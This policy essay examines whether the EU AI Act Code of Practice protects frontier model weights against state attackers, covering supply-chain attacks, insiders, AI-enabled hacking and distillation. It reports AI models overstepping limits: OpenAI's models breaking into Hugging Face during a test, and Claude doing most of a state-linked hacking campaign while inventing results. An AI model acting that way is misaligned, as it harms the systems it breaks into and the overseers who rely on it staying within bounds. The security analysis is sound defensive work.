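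Stealing a model that is already on the market would give a thief only a short lead, because the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about three months in general ability and six to seven months in hacking. A company's unreleased models are a better target, because nobody outside the company has anything comparable.

Western agencies have said for years that China steals technology on a large scale, and the heads of five countries' security services repeated the charge together in October 2023. On 26 August 2026, the NSA (2026), America's signals-intelligence agency, and the FBI jointly warned about QTFY, a China-linked group that attacks military and critical-infrastructure targets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that he was sure people were trying to steal his industry's technical secrets and that they might be succeeding. None of these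 sources is neutral, since the agencies compete for budgets and Anthropic campaigns for tighter chip controls. But Anthropic also says in its security policy that it does not expect to stop state programmes that target it, an admission that does not help it commercially.

### What has actually happened at AI companies?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral weights leaked through people who had received approved copies, rather than through break-ins. In the best-documented intrusion of 2026, the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI did not mention stolen weights in its account.

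Hackers have taken information other than model weights. In 2023 someone got into an internal OpenAI forum and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI thought the hacker was a private individual and did not tell the FBI. The public learned of the break-in from the press only a year later. The Russian group that broke into Microsoft was looking, at least at first, for what the company knew about the group.

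The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that states have not tried. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intruders usually stay hidden for years. A provider whose weights were copied in 2025 might therefore not know it yet, and if it did, it would have had little reason to announce the theft.

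### How much bigger is a state operation?

The table compares the largest operations in RAND's two state classes with the outside attacker in the Code. It assumes the gang works for six months and the top-priority operation lasts three years.

| | Routine operation by a leading agency | Top-priority operation by the most capable states |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
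| Work in person-months | 20 times as much | 600 times as much |
| Budget | About 8.5 times as large | About 850 times as large |
| Prior access | Can intercept communications | Access that the state has built up over decades |

Prior access is probably a state's most important advantage over the gang that the Code's measures are meant to stop, which starts outside the company with no way in. A state may already control a phone network that the staff use, or have a person inside a supplier, before anyone decides to go after the weights. It also has less to fear from the police.

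### Where are the default measures weakest?

Appendix 4 has no measure for checking suppliers. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to network software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers, including Microsoft, installed the update. The code reached them through regular updating, which is one of the appendix's default measures. Customers could hardly have spotted the code themselves, but a bad update would do less damage to a company that keeps its weights on separate machines with very little outside software.

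According to RAND, a leading agency may also know of many software flaws that the makers don't, and no update can fix those. In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky, whose staff are experts in such attacks, discovered that someone had used several previously unknown flaws to infect its employees' iPhones. A provider has to assume that some break-ins will succeed, so it needs further barriers behind the first one, which Appendix 4 does not require.

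States can also get people hired. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired a software engineer who turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4's detection software caught him almost at once, when his new work computer started to load malware. The Code's default measures include both background checks, which failed here, and detection software, which worked. But a more patient spy would have done nothing suspicious for the first year.

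Experts disagree most about attacks that rely on physical access. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian officers in The Hague trying to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from the car park next door. Appendix 4 requires secure wireless networks and inspections of the provider's premises, which would help against this kind of attack. It does not cover stray signals from computers or tampering with equipment before delivery. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about shielded rooms and similar measures for protecting AI techniques, some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. The intelligence experts have seen more of these attacks but may overestimate how often they happen.

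A company has even less protection against the government of the country it operates in. RAND mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, and warns that weights are much harder to secure when intelligence services use state power against a company in their own country. Encryption does little if officials can order an engineer to decrypt the weights.

### Has AI made the yardstick obsolete?

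The Code describes its outside attacker by team size and budget, but AI changes what a team with a given size and budget can do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. AI agents did an estimated 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for only a few decisions in each attack. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude also invented some results, such as login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its output. According to Bengio and colleagues, security analyses by AI companies show other state-linked groups using AI tools.

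In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test without a human attacker. They found and used unknown flaws of a kind that a gang with EUR 1 million could barely afford a few years ago. Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that researchers at Epoch AI already expected this of leading models, based on expert assessments and hacking benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since signed an open letter warning of a growing threat of AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026).

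Prices give a rough idea of the change. RAND used $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to buy or develop one flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. At that price, the gang's whole budget would buy two. An open model can make Firefox attacks from security fixes for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI, so the same budget would buy more than 1,000 of them. The two are not equivalent, because the Firefox attacks fail against anyone who has installed the fix. But the Code's call for "regular" updates now looks dated, because a company that updates once a month gives a gang up to four weeks to use an attack that a model may write in hours.

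Labour is getting cheaper in the same way. If an agent costs EUR 10 an hour to run, half of the gang's budget pays for 50,000 hours, whereas ten people work about 10,000 hours in six months. An agent's hour is worth less than an expert's, and a thousand agents may all get stuck at the same point. Still, a gang that spends its money on agents can search far more of a company's network for mistakes than the drafters probably had in mind.

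The Code does not specify what tools the ten professionals have. If the AI Office takes the definition to mean ten professionals working today, who use AI agents, the standard rises as the tools improve, without an amendment. If the definition means ten professionals as they worked in 2024, when RAND wrote the original description, the standard is already out of date. The first reading is better, since signatories to the Code are expected to keep up with the state of the art.

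Even on that reading, AI does not give a gang all the capabilities of a state. AI agents can find software flaws and write convincing emails, but they can't plant someone in a chip factory or protect a burglar from arrest. A gang gains mostly in software attacks, where a routine state operation used to be far ahead.

#### The same tools help defenders

Providers can have a model search their code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and repeat the search every night. In a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, the finalists' AI systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Models can also check security alerts overnight, when a small security team is asleep.

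AI companies also have an advantage over other targets because they get the best models first. A gang that relies on downloadable models is about half a year behind in hacking ability, and one that uses a leading closed model has to get past its safeguards. An AI company can use its own newest model without those safeguards, months before release.

A provider still has to act on what the model finds. It can fix its own code in a day but must wait for suppliers to fix theirs, and it has to close every serious gap because a thief needs only one. AI also writes a growing share of the code that needs checking. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on getting AI to write more secure code fifth in importance among the measures they considered. A company that uses these tools well is probably safer from gangs than it was two years ago, and one that doesn't is probably in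 much more danger.

### Does the Code ask too little?

One argument for a stricter rule is that states are the attackers most likely to succeed. They have the most skill and often the strongest motive, so a minimum standard that doesn't require protection against them covers only weaker attackers.

A model stolen by one intelligence service could leak to others, who could use it with no safeguards and no monitoring by its provider. That risk remains even if, as a defender of the Code might argue, theft by a state is a problem for diplomats because a government is less likely than a terrorist group to use a model for an indiscriminate attack. In 2017 hackers published a set of NSA tools. North Korea built one of them into WannaCry, malware that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and Russia used it in NotPetya, which cost more than $10 billion according to RAND.

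The other main argument for a stricter rule is that some defences against states take a long time to put in place, because they require new buildings, vetted staff and different suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may ever need such defences to plan the slowest items now, even if full use is years away. The Code asks signatories to forecast when their models will become more dangerous and to describe the security they would need by then, which should bring some of this planning forward. But a provider that does not expect a state attack can leave it out of the forecast, and if it later comes to expect one, it may be three years late in starting the slowest work.

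#### "No company can stop a top state alone"

The evidence for this reply is good. In 2024 RAND considered it impossible to protect against top-priority state operations, and Gekker and colleagues write that no single company can handle the threats from states. Victims of state operations include American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft.

Companies still have reason to defend against states. Most state operations are not top-priority ones, and the defences RAND lists against routine operations don't depend on new research. Imperfect defences can also help. Each time an agency exploits a flaw that defenders don't know about, it risks exposing the flaw and losing it for other operations, so it may look elsewhere if a target is harder to breach.

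Delaying a theft also helps because model weights lose value as they age. If downloadable models catch up with a new closed model after about three months, a defence that holds for three months removes most of what the thief stood to gain.

#### "It costs too much and slows research"

Cost is the weaker half of this objection, at least for the largest companies. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026. If each costs the company $500,000 a year, which is a guess, the total is $75 million a year. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, a model from 2023. Leading developers now spend far more than that on a new model, but a small provider could not afford $75 million a year.

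The time lost to strict isolation is harder to dismiss. Researchers can't work remotely, share results or use ordinary software, and safety research slows along with everything else. The experts who spoke to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly agreed that strong security was expensive and that it was needed to stop a state. They disagreed about whether a given secret was worth the expense. It plainly isn't worth it for a model that only writes better emails, but the answer is much less obvious for one that could automate AI research or help a novice make a weapon. A rule could apply only to models of the second kind.

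Companies also fear that rivals that have not signed the Code will overtake them. Non-signatories have the same duty under Article 55, so the AI Office could reduce this problem by asking them equally hard questions about attacks by states.

#### "Only governments can provide the missing pieces"

Providers cannot read classified warnings, vet staff the way intelligence agencies do, or buy some kinds of government encryption equipment. A strict rule would therefore depend on help from a state, and in the EU it isn't clear which one. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the EU has no spy agency. France could help Mistral, but most of the leading models belong to American companies, and the obvious state to help them is the US. If complying with an EU rule required American clearances and equipment, the US government could decide which companies were able to comply.

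That is a good reason to keep the most demanding level of security out of EU law for now, but it doesn't justify leaving out every measure stronger than those needed to stop a criminal gang. A company can limit outgoing data in hardware, isolate the machines that store its weights and add further layers of defence without involving any government.

#### "A duty nobody can meet is unenforceable"

A rule requiring companies to prevent all theft of weights by states would be useless, because the AI Office would have to punish careful and careless companies alike. Legislators usually avoid this problem by requiring precautions instead of results. The third draft of the Code did this by calling for SL4 or its equivalent where a provider could foresee a routine state operation. The Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, so a company that took every reasonable precaution and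 still lost its weights would have a good defence.

Signatories can't go ahead with a model unless the risk from theft is acceptable. A company that excuses weak security by saying its attackers are too strong must therefore count those attackers when it assesses that risk, and it may find that it can't go ahead.

The drafters could reasonably have kept the third draft's rule on routine state operations for the most dangerous models. They were right not to require protection against the most determined attacks by the most capable states, because no company could have shown that it had such protection.

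### What can a state get without the weights?

Anyone who can use a model can copy some of its abilities by distillation, which means sending the "teacher" model many questions and training a weaker "student" model on the answers. Developers commonly distill their own models, and the practice isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

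The US government says that Chinese companies do it on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported the accusation in April and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already blamed companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published details in a joint advisory, which named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said that the six had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) in millions of requests since late 2024. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams, and used software that switched to another route whenever one was blocked.

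The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work rather than a supplement to it, and that the Chinese government "likely" knew about it, but not that the government ordered it. Some of their details look careless. For example, they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out.

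China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry called the accusations smears, according to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026). The commerce ministry had also argued in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

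The two governments hardly dispute that Chinese companies distil American models, but they disagree about whether it is wrong and how much of Chinese models' progress it explains. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Nobody has published an experiment that could settle this, such as training the same model with and without answers from American models.

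*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026), a separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, found Chinese military researchers training their own systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

#### Why protecting the weights does not prevent it

Distillation needs very little data. In one project that the Reuters reporters describe, researchers in Shanghai started with about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. If each example has 1,000 words, the whole set is about 65 megabytes, roughly 1/30,000 the size of a 2-terabyte set of weights. An output limit that would delay a weight thief for months would therefore have no noticeable effect on distillation at this scale.

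RAND counts distillation among its 38 routes for attackers, but Appendix 4 has no measure designed to stop it. It is doubtful that Commitment 6 covers distillation, because a customer who pays for answers has not taken the model. A customer who gets round a ban by opening accounts through a reseller might count as having "unauthorised access", which the Code does not define, but the drafters were probably thinking of hackers.

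The American agencies recommend that AI companies look for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately runs at maximum usage, and share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is risky, because a company that misjudges a customer will give worse answers to an honest hospital or software firm without telling it.

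Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the copier still needs chips to train the student model. It also works only on models that outsiders can use. A state that distils a model on sale therefore has less reason to steal that model's weights, and relatively more reason to steal the weights of models a company keeps to itself, whose position under the AI Act is least certain.

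### What would close the gap?

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national deterrence strategy first in importance, ahead of every technical measure. Under such a strategy, a government announces in advance what it will do to a state that steals or sabotages important AI systems. The EU can use its cyber sanctions for this. It first imposed them in July 2020, on people and organisations from Russia, China and North Korea, but they have not visibly reduced state hacking. Deterrence also works only if the victim notices the theft and can show who did it, so it depends on the detection measures in Appendix 4.

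Partnerships between governments and AI companies came sixth. Governments would share secret intelligence about planned attacks, help to vet staff, and pay for protection that benefits the public more than the company. Sharing warnings is probably the quickest to set up. It would also help the AI Office apply the law, because a provider that has received an official warning about a particular state can hardly claim that it does not expect an attack.

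A tamper-proof module for weights, hardware that lets people run a model without being able to read its weights, ranked eighth. If it worked, even an intruder who controlled the whole server couldn't steal the weights. RAND recommended in 2024 that something similar be developed. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from several of the recommendations, including the partnerships. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

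Secure buildings take the longest to put in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the isolated facilities needed to defend against the most capable states to require special construction, official approval and perhaps government involvement, all of which can take years. They also list on-site living quarters and limits on researchers' travel as possible requirements. Few AI researchers would accept such conditions today, and some would move to a competitor.

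Published time estimates are fairly consistent. RAND's estimate of five years from 2024 points to 2029, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. There are far fewer public figures for the total cost, so it is hard for legislators to judge whether the protection is worth requiring. Anthropic's prototypes of isolated environments could help provide this information, since the company built them partly to measure how much productivity it would lose.

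These dates may be too late for the models that most need protection. If Anthropic's models can automate top research teams' work by early 2027, which the company considers plausible, then for a year or two a leading company will hold weights that any major power would want, without defences that could stop a state from stealing them. During that time, the company could keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and keep its strongest model off the internet. It could also delay training the next one.
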